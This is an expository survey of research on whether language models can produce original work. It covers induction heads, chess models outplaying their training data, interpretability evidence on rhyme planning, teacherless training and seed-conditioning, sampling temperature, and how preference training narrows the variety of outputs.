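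Suppose the user's request mentions a workbook sheet named "Kestrel_7b", a name that appears nowhere in the training data and splits into the tokens "Kestrel", "_7" and "b". Once the model has written "Kestrel", the circuit finds that token in the request and raises the probability of "_7", which followed it there. After the model writes "_7", the circuit raises the probability of "b" in the same way. The circuit has learned a general pattern, that text repeats itself, rather than a list of names, so it works as well for a new name as for one from the training data.

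The model needs a looser match to fill in the column letters. When it reaches the sum range in SUMIFS, it has to connect that position with the user's description of where the amounts are, although the two share no tokens. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 and 2022, and found heads in larger models that match by meaning, for example between a sentence and its translation. In small transformers, they saw the copying circuits form at a definite stage of training, when the models also became better at using earlier text. They had weaker evidence that the same circuits account for most in-context learning in large models, because it was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

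Writing a new formula requires this kind of copying, because a model that never copied from the request could give only general advice about SUMIFS. N-gram searches still count the answer as new because they compare it with the training texts, not the prompt.

### Playing better than the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns its parts from people can do better than the best of those people. They used chess, where ratings measure skill. They took about a billion games from Lichess and trained several transformers to predict the game records character by character. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received neither the rules nor a view of the board.

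The models were rated on their games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most likely token, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

The explanation resembles a majority vote. Take three players in a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favorite mistake, a different one for each player. Training on their games teaches a model the average:

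| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Model at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mistake X | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Mistake Y | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Mistake Z | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

At temperature 1, the model plays no better than the players. At a temperature close to zero, it always plays the good move, even though each player usually gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model that has learned the average of its sources exactly. At temperature 1, the model can't beat its best source, but at a low temperature it can whenever the most popular choices are better than that source's choices.

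In the chess games, a low temperature helped most in a small number of positions, as one would expect if players mostly play well but blunder at critical moments. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, rose by only about two percentage points.

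The method works under conditions that the example makes visible:

- *The mistakes must differ.* If all three players preferred mistake X, the model at low temperature would always play X. The researchers think this is why the model trained on players up to 1,500 failed, since their moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. They could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames.
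- *Good choices must already be fairly common in the data.* A vote cannot discover a move that nobody plays.
- *There must be a measure of better and worse that the sources share.* Chess has one, and so do factual questions. The same researchers found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers about Wikipedia passages. Poetry has no such measure, and the most popular next line is seldom the best one.

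Zhang and colleagues describe their result as removing errors, and say it offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise. Their proof assumes that the model faces the same kinds of situations as in training. But hardly any chess position after about the fifteenth move has occurred before. To vote on such a position, the model has to group it with similar ones from other games, which again requires it to have learned something more general than a list.

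### Where combination breaks down

The Skill-Mix scores fall as the number of skills rises. With six skills on the standard version, GPT-4 earned 84% of the points for individual skills, but it got all six right in only 29% of tasks. If each skill succeeded independently 84% of the time, all six would succeed 35% of the time. So most of the decline seems to come from occasional failures, where one skill is missing or badly used, rather than from a collapse at some limit. The choice of skills may matter as much as their number. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) notes that two rhetorical skills, or two logical ones, might be easier to combine than one of each. All the models in the table date from 2023, so we can't infer the limit for current models from these scores.

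Other failures come from combining parts that fit locally but not as a whole. Image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers and limbs, and Kamb and Ganguli's theory reproduces the three-legged trousers that their trained networks drew. In the late steps, each pixel depends on a window less than about five pixels wide, so areas on opposite sides of the picture develop into legs independently, without any check on the total number. A transformer has no such window, but it can still fail if its training lacks variety, as the taxi model trained on shortest routes did after detours.

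A model may also be able to make many combinations yet use only a few. Bao and colleagues got similar ideas from models that did not reason before answering, and they call this a "hivemind."

Some critics accept that models combine ideas well but argue that combination is not enough for the most important discoveries. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, on Schneier on Security, argues that current systems are very good at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep new theory, such as identifying the objects central to a question. This is close to Boden's distinction between combinational and transformational creativity. The article's judgement is about the results published so far, so one clear counterexample would overturn it.

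In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason why the weakness might last. He argues that models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering formal proof, but lack a mechanism for abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis that would explain the facts. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with little observational data to find patterns in. The example is hard to generalise from, because almost no physicists have made a comparable leap either. It is also hard to test, because current models were trained on a century of textbooks on relativity. A fair test would need a capable model trained only on texts from before 1915.

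## Whether models plan beyond the next token

Combining parts is harder when an early part has to suit a later one. Suppose a poem begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A human poet would probably think of the rabbit first and then find a comparison that ends with it. A language model has to output "like a" before "rabbit".

A language model outputs one token at a time, but its activations could still represent later ones. Researchers can test this by searching the activations for information about later words, then changing that information to see whether the text changes. A model plans implicitly if it represents a later token and uses it to choose the tokens before it, and explicitly if it writes out a plan in its reasoning steps.

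### Why training can reward looking ahead

Some next tokens are hard to predict without a guess about the token after them. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "a" or "an", depending on the noun. Leaving adjectives aside, the probability of "an" is a sum over all the nouns *w* that begin with a vowel sound:

$$p(\text{an})=\sum_{w}p(\text{an } w)$$

Suppose "an" makes up 20% of such articles in general. A model that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 2.3 bits on "an" when the text continues "an accountant". A model that gave "accountant" a 90% chance of coming next after the article would give "an" at least 90%, so its loss on "an" would be at most 0.15 bits.

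Transformers also have a reason to prepare for tokens much further ahead, because attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. If *h<sub>s</sub>* stands for the activations at position *s*, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the loss on token *t*, then the effect of a small change in *h<sub>s</sub>* on the average loss over *N* tokens is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}$$

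The first term of the sum concerns the next token, and the rest concern later ones. So if a model works out at the end of one line which words would rhyme with it, that can improve its prediction eight tokens later.

During pretraining, a model lowers its loss by accurately predicting the words of poets who planned their rhymes. It gets no reward for steering a line towards a good rhyme itself, because the text is already written. If a poet chose "like a" to set up "rabbit", guessing that the line will end in "rabbit" makes "like a" easier to predict. When the model later writes its own poem, the same computation can steer its words towards the rhyme.

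Next-token training may reward planning only weakly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" is penalized on only that one token, because the training text then supplies "an" and makes "accountant" easy to predict. Planning is also hard to learn, because each kind of task seems to need its own mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn it only after they run out of simpler ways to lower the loss. Reinforcement learning might encourage planning more strongly, since a model then has to continue from its own badly planned words.

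### Knowing when to break a line

Predicting only the next token can still require a lot of computation. Many text files have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model processing such a file has to predict where each line ends. To do this well, it needs the maximum width, the number of characters on the current line and the length of the next word. The model receives tokens as arbitrary symbols rather than as strings of letters, so it also has to learn how long each token is.

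Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, handles this task. The network adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep a running character count. The counts lie along a curve in the space of possible activations. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers have matched to some property of the text, and different features respond to different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that each respond to one location in an animal's surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of a series of geometric steps that ends in the prediction.

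A line break is a single token, but to predict it correctly a model needs some estimate of a word that will appear only after the break. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the test on open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model performs.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of implicit planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of the same model, which used the poem about the carrot as its main example. The researchers traced which features had led the model to write "rabbit" and found important ones at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active there.

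When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" (discussed in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). The words leading up to the last one changed too. A comparison with "like a" suits a rabbit but not a habit. When the researchers added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model ended its line with "green" even though it does not rhyme.

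Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, considers another result the strongest evidence of planning. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each position in the prompt, and the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. If the model had chosen its rhyme at the last moment, a change several words earlier should not have altered the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

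The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of the tracing method, explains that it follows the steps of a "replacement model", which approximates part of the real network with more readable components. A trace is therefore only a hypothesis about the real model. The experiments that changed the model's output are better evidence, but outsiders can't repeat them because Anthropic doesn't release the model.

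### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues split planning into two stages:

- *Forward planning* means that the network represents something about a goal word at an earlier position, and that this affects whether the model later produces the word.
- *Backward planning* means that the network uses this representation to choose the words before the goal.

A model could plan forward without planning backward. It might keep the sound "-abbit" available throughout the line, choose the earlier words without regard to the ending, and then pick whichever rhyme fits best. Only backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to suit a planned ending, would explain a line whose earlier words fit its last one.

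The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme, they calculated the difference between a model's average activations at the end of lines with two different rhymes, such as "sick" and "pain". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line, a technique called steering. When one first line ended in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

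In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", gives no sign that the line should rhyme. If the model still tends to choose "trick", the earlier words in the line must favour that ending. All the models chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the test was repeated on steered lines, the results were similar for the new rhyme.

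A simpler task, answering questions, gave the same result. Steering the models from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart" made them write "an" less often and "a" more often before they reached the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that all these models plan implicitly, though the small ones do so more weakly.

Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious after studying one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen-3, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With prompts like the one about financial records, only the 14-billion model reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, and the smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion model had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching them off made it worse at choosing "an". Multiplying such features by five helped models with 4 billion or more parameters in cases where they had failed. When the researchers froze all the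 other features, most of this improvement disappeared. So the "accountant" features work mainly through further steps in the network, rather than by directly raising the score of "an".

Small models may also represent the later word but fail to use it when choosing the words before it. In a similar task about how many dogs remain, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

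In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. They then tested whether the rewritten second line made the new rhyme more likely. When they removed the line's last word and kept the steering on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often from its original line as from the rewritten one, so they saw no strong backward planning.

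Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so differences between the tests must account for part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line favours its own rhyme more than chance would. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a rewritten line suits the new rhyme better than the original line did, which is harder to show. They also kept steering while the model produced the last word, so it could get the rhyme from the steering and needed the line less. Their method missed a fair number of rhyme features, and incomplete steering would obscure any difference between the two lines.

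The studies' detailed findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active, and attention retrieves the rhyme from the first line. In some couplets, the largest model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", just before a phrase like "in the night". In the four couplets they analysed, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, which also mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Most of these open models therefore seem to prepare a closing phrase rather than compose a whole line around its last word.

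### Where the network keeps the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line may change a plan, or only the network's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model with no plan would also switch rhymes if it used that record near the end of the second line. Evidence from the line break is stronger, because a line break has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, these probes worked much better than probes on the words just after the line break. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. Any information these models represent about distant words seems to appear when a task such as rhyming calls for it.

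A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. In one case, the model then ended the next line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", instead of a rhyme for "fright". Each entry in the table shows how often, in 100 attempts, copying the activations at all layers made the model use the other line's rhyme.

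| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the information at its line break. About halfway through its layers, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the line to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models seem to draw on the rhyming word directly. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has a planning site at the line break, since a 9-billion-parameter model has one and a 70-billion-parameter model apparently doesn't. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages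 are rough.

Jacopin looked for the same site in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with that word in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme stayed the same, as in the typical result "Around the beach he soon found out". Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

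Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than these models, and Jacopin treats the result as limiting the scope of Anthropic's finding rather than refuting it. The result does show that a model can rhyme without planning the rhyme at the line break.

### When nothing in the text gives the goal

A model writing a couplet can take its target rhyme from the first line. The writer of a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" has no such guide, and has to think of sneakers, notice the link to both shoes and spies, and only then write the question.

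*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks with this structure to test whether next-token training is a poor way to learn it. Two of the tasks use a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. The model never receives the graph, so it has to learn the links from examples. It then has to produce new examples of the same kind.

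| Task | What the model has to produce | What it loosely resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two points, then a third "parent" point linked to both | A pun that links two unrelated words |
| Triangle discovery | Three points that are all linked to each other | A crossword, or a contradiction among known facts |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that can form a closed ring | A puzzle that has a solution |
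| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that can form a chain | A puzzle that has a solution |

The discovery tasks are modelled on Boden's combinational creativity and the construction tasks on exploratory creativity. For a set *T* of outputs, the score is

$$\text{score}(T)=\frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are coherent and not in the training data}}{\text{number of outputs in } T}$$

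An output is coherent if it obeys the rules of the task. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are copies of training examples and 10 break the rules. If the other 30 include only 20 different outputs, the score is 0.2, because copies, incoherent outputs and repeats don't count.

The researchers gave Gemma 2B, a pretrained Google model, further training on each task, either with ordinary next-token training alone or with a mix of that and "teacherless" training. In teacherless training, the model has to predict all the tokens of an example at once, with meaningless placeholders in place of the earlier tokens. Adding it raised the scores on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the discovery tasks. With next-token training alone, the model also copied many more of its training examples.

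They also trained smaller models, with about 90 million parameters. One was a diffusion model for text, which starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. Teacherless training helped the small transformers little or not at all, perhaps because it is a harder objective to learn.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain the gap with the sibling task. The natural method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in each training example, so a next-token model is given both children before it has to predict the parent, and can look up the parent they share. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting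 the last token no longer trains it to choose a parent in advance.

The model then has to learn which second child can follow each first child, without going through the parent. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 100,000 ordered pairs of children with the same parent, counting a child paired with itself. The shortcut therefore requires far more training data, and a model without enough tends to repeat the pairs it has seen. Putting the parent first would make the sibling task much easier. In the other three tasks, no order helps, because each part depends on all the others.

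The transformers with teacherless training still wrote their answers one token at a time, so the low scores in this experiment came from how the models were trained rather than from the left-to-right format. A network that outputs single tokens can plan, but training it on single tokens may do little to teach it how.

### Making the random choice first

Ordinary sampling adds randomness at every token. Nagarajan and colleagues tried adding it at the start instead, a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a seed, a meaningless string of random characters, before each training example, and gave the trained model new seeds when it generated text.

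The seeds were unrelated to the examples that followed them, but a model that always took the most likely token still produced varied and original outputs, because each new seed led to a different one. Longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, Gemma 2B scored close to zero with temperature sampling because it kept producing the same few outputs. The comparison between next-token and teacherless training used seeds for both. Seeds made the outputs more varied but did not reduce copying, so they solve a different problem from teacherless training. Seeds did not improve the diffusion model.

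The researchers do not fully understand why seeds help. They suggest that a model without a seed has to represent several possible ideas at once and compute a next-token distribution that covers them all, while a seed lets it settle on one idea. Claude's line break, with "rabbit" and "habit" both active, looks like a small case of representing several ideas at once, but this is only an analogy, and Claude still wrote a good line from there. In the small transformers, the advantage of seeds on the discovery tasks depended on a common setting that limits sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Users can't get this effect by adding seeds to an existing model, because the model has to learn to use them in training.

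### From small graphs to large models

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that small tasks are most informative when a method fails on them, because it will then fail on harder tasks too. This is reasonable for a given model and amount of data, but next-token training did not fail completely here. It needed more examples, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. Large models have seen enormous numbers of examples of common patterns such as rhymes and articles. A shortage of examples is more likely to matter for rare and subtle patterns, which are also where one would look for original work.

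For Gemma 2B, the study varied only the further training, after the model had already learned language by next-token prediction. It did not pretrain any large model with a different objective. In a first test on real text, the larger GPT-2 models wrote slightly more varied summaries of news articles, at the same quality, after teacherless training. The smaller models showed no gain, and on one of the two collections of articles the gain was not always visible. The tasks also reward only new examples of a pattern the model has already seen, so they don't test Boden's transformational creativity.

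A model may avoid part of the problem by reasoning in writing before it answers. It can write "sneakers" first and then build the question around it, which turns the hard order of the sibling task into the easy one. The triangle task has no easy order, so the model would have to propose candidates and check them. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test this. They doubt that written trial and error can cover a large space of possibilities, and they note that methods such as reinforcement learning are designed to improve single answers, not to make answers differ from one another.

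## Sampling settings, preference training and the sameness of outputs

How much a model's answers vary depends partly on post-training and on how the program draws tokens, and developers can change both without giving up next-token prediction. An assistant that gets five separate requests for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, but this repetition alone doesn't confirm the sceptic's view that prediction favours what is already familiar.

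### What randomness adds

Random sampling adds no knowledge, because it only chooses among tokens to which the network has already given some probability, but without it a model writes less like a person. Suppose a novelist uses the expected word in 90% of places and a less expected one in the other 10%. A model that has learned these habits perfectly will use the expected word everywhere if it always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. If the novelist's choices are independent, only about one in 38,000 of her passages with 100 such places would have the expected word in all of them. Greedy decoding therefore produces text very unlike the writing the model learned from, which helps explain why the results are dull.

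Sampling brings back the less expected words, and higher temperatures make them more frequent. But a vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones. Suppose ten tokens would suit the next position and each has a score of 15, while the other 49,990 have a score of 0. The softmax formula then gives these chances of drawing an unsuitable token:

| Temperature | From the whole vocabulary | From the 50 most likely tokens |
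|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.0001% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.2% |

Each unsuitable token remains very unlikely, but together they hold most of the probability. Programs therefore often combine temperature with a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, as in the last column. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

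Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the popular belief that temperature controls creativity in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open assistant from Meta, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, and kept the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Then 36 people each rated five of the stories on five-point scales, comparing them with the story the model wrote by always choosing the most likely token.

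Each extra unit of temperature raised the stories' novelty ratings by about 0.3 points and lowered their coherence ratings by about 0.24 points, though the effect on coherence was only just statistically significant. Over the whole temperature range, novelty rose by roughly 0.6 points and coherence fell by about half a point. Temperature had no reliable effect on how well the sentences were connected or how typical the text was of a story.

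The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their meanings automatically. The stories from high temperatures overlapped heavily with those from lower ones. Raising the temperature made the model reach its unusual stories sooner, but it did not seem to make a different set of stories possible.

The test used one prompt, one model from 2023 and only 31 rated stories, and the cut-off excluded the tokens that do the most damage at high temperatures. "Novel" also meant different from the model's own greedy story, not from what people have written. Still, other work supports the result. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that generated text tends to be poor when it is either very predictable or very improbable. The word lists on which GPT-4 scored better at higher temperatures avoided this problem, because ten unrelated nouns don't have to make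 sense together.

### An argument for a fixed ceiling

David Cropley, a creativity researcher at the University of South Australia, turned the conflict between likely and new into a formula in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025). He starts from the standard definition of creativity as novelty plus effectiveness. If a model gives a token probability *p*, he takes *p* as its effectiveness and 1 − *p* as its novelty, and multiplies them:

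$$\text{creativity}=p\,(1-p)$$

The product reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas* reports this as a cap on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley places that level at the boundary between what psychologists call "little-c" (everyday) and "Pro-c" (professional) creativity. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he concludes that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture whose ideas are not tied to past statistical patterns.

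The algebra is right, but it holds for any number between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on any fact about language models. By the chain rule, every process that produces text, including a novelist's writing, has next-token probabilities. The formula would therefore also cap human authors at 0.25, unless something other than the formula distinguishes them from language models.

Probability also differs from effectiveness. The end row "200" in the spreadsheet formula had a probability of only 0.30, but the formula works perfectly with either "200" or "500". A model that relies on the shortcut that amounts are usually in column C can assign a high probability to a wrong letter. Likely tokens fit better on average, so probability is a rough guide to effectiveness, but the ceiling requires the two to be equal. If an unlikely token can be fully effective, novelty and effectiveness can both be close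 to 1, and so can their product.

Treating improbability as novelty has a similar problem. An end row of 731 would be less likely than one of 200, but it would not be a new idea.

The formula also scores single tokens, whereas people judge whole works. Take a text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half. Every token gets the maximum score of 0.25. The probability of the whole text is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100}\approx 8\times10^{-31}$$

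or about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>. If we apply the formula to the text as a whole, its effectiveness is 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> and its creativity is almost zero, whatever the text contains. The result thus depends on how one divides the text. In ordinary terms, a series of plausible steps can lead to a whole that nobody would have predicted.

A weaker version of Cropley's concern still holds. If a brilliant word and a clumsy one both have a probability of 1%, random sampling picks them equally often, whereas a human writer can try both and keep the better one. For a model to reliably produce wording that is both unusual and good, either the network must give good unusual wording more probability than bad, or something must select among the results afterwards. The open models in Saakyan and colleagues' study apparently did the first badly, since their rarer phrases fitted the context less well.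 The size of this problem depends on how good the model's predictions are, and it is not a fixed limit.

### How preference training narrows the output

Unlike temperature, post-training changes the distribution the model has learned. In a common form of preference training, developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

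Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters themselves cause much of the narrowing. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. The researchers therefore split the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into its real usefulness *u* and a bonus for being typical, which they measure by the probability the base model gives the answer:

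$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The distribution that does this best is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model tells one coffee joke 20% of the time and eight others 10% of the time each, and all nine are equally good. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 4. The common joke then has 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, times the weight of each other joke, and its share rises from 20% to 67%. If β is 0.1, its share rises to 94%. An exponent of 4 works like a temperature of 0.25, but it acts on whole answers instead of tokens, and a user can't undo it by changing a setting.

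The formula also shows a second cause of narrowing, which would remain even if raters had no preference for typical answers. An answer that raters only slightly prefer can become the usual one. With β at 0.1, if raters find one answer better than another by 0.2 units, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4.

To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65 (each ±0.07), depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. If typicality had made no difference, α would have been close to zero.

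However, typical answers may be clearer or better organised than other equally correct ones, so part of the measured effect could be good judgement instead of bias. The researchers also estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to predict how much a given model's outputs will narrow.

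Studies disagree about which stage of post-training removes the most variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work in which training models to imitate chosen answers preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set got answers that all meant the same thing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study that found large losses at the earlier imitation stage. Both may be right. Skobelev, Fithian and Han review the evidence in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) and report that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families. They also note that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference for general instructions.

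Sometimes the sameness of outputs has a much more specific cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of combining the name Elias with a lighthouse in its fiction to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A habit that looks like a general limit on a model's creativity may therefore come from a few thousand documents that a developer could replace.

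### Asking for several answers at once

Only retraining could restore the alternatives if post-training had erased them, but *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompting method that needs no retraining. The user asks for five coffee jokes "with their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so they may not match its actual next-token distributions.

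The researchers tried this on assistants including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They scored variety much as the Divergent Association Task does, by the average distance between vectors, but with whole answers in place of single words. The scores below are percentages, averaged over models, and a higher score means more variety:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
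|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the answers in the last column the most varied. Quality scores from another language model fell somewhat with this basic method, mainly for smaller models. The quality of the poems stayed high with a version of the method in which the model first reasoned step by step.

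Asking for five answers at once accounted alone for about 60% of the improvement for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. The probabilities may add little in other settings. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers together, or slightly worse.

The chain rule suggests why asking for a list of five jokes gives more variety than asking for one joke five times. Separate requests all start from the same text, so the same joke is the most likely one each time. In a list, the model predicts each joke from text that includes the earlier ones. Lists of jokes in the training data seldom repeat themselves, so the most likely list is a varied one. Since this works without any change to the parameters, the model must still be able to produce other jokes after post-training.

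Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that favour good but rare answers when choosing training examples, and one that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

### The same answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether using several models instead of one gives more variety. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for slogans and product descriptions. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times at temperature 1 and compared the answers' vectors.

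In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Raising the temperature to 2 with a min-p cut-off reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

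The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results and repeated part of the work with 15 other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two groups. Some answers offered several metaphors. The river appeared in 80.5% of their models' answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the answers Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

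Their more general objection is about what the similarity scores mean. Jiang and colleagues used answers to *different* requests as a reference point, and those answers have a similarity of about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that used clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The original study's figure of 61% is two to three times as high, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

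The newer models' answers were about as varied as the older models' on the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase, many more answers became hard to classify, and nobody tested whether the metaphors were good.

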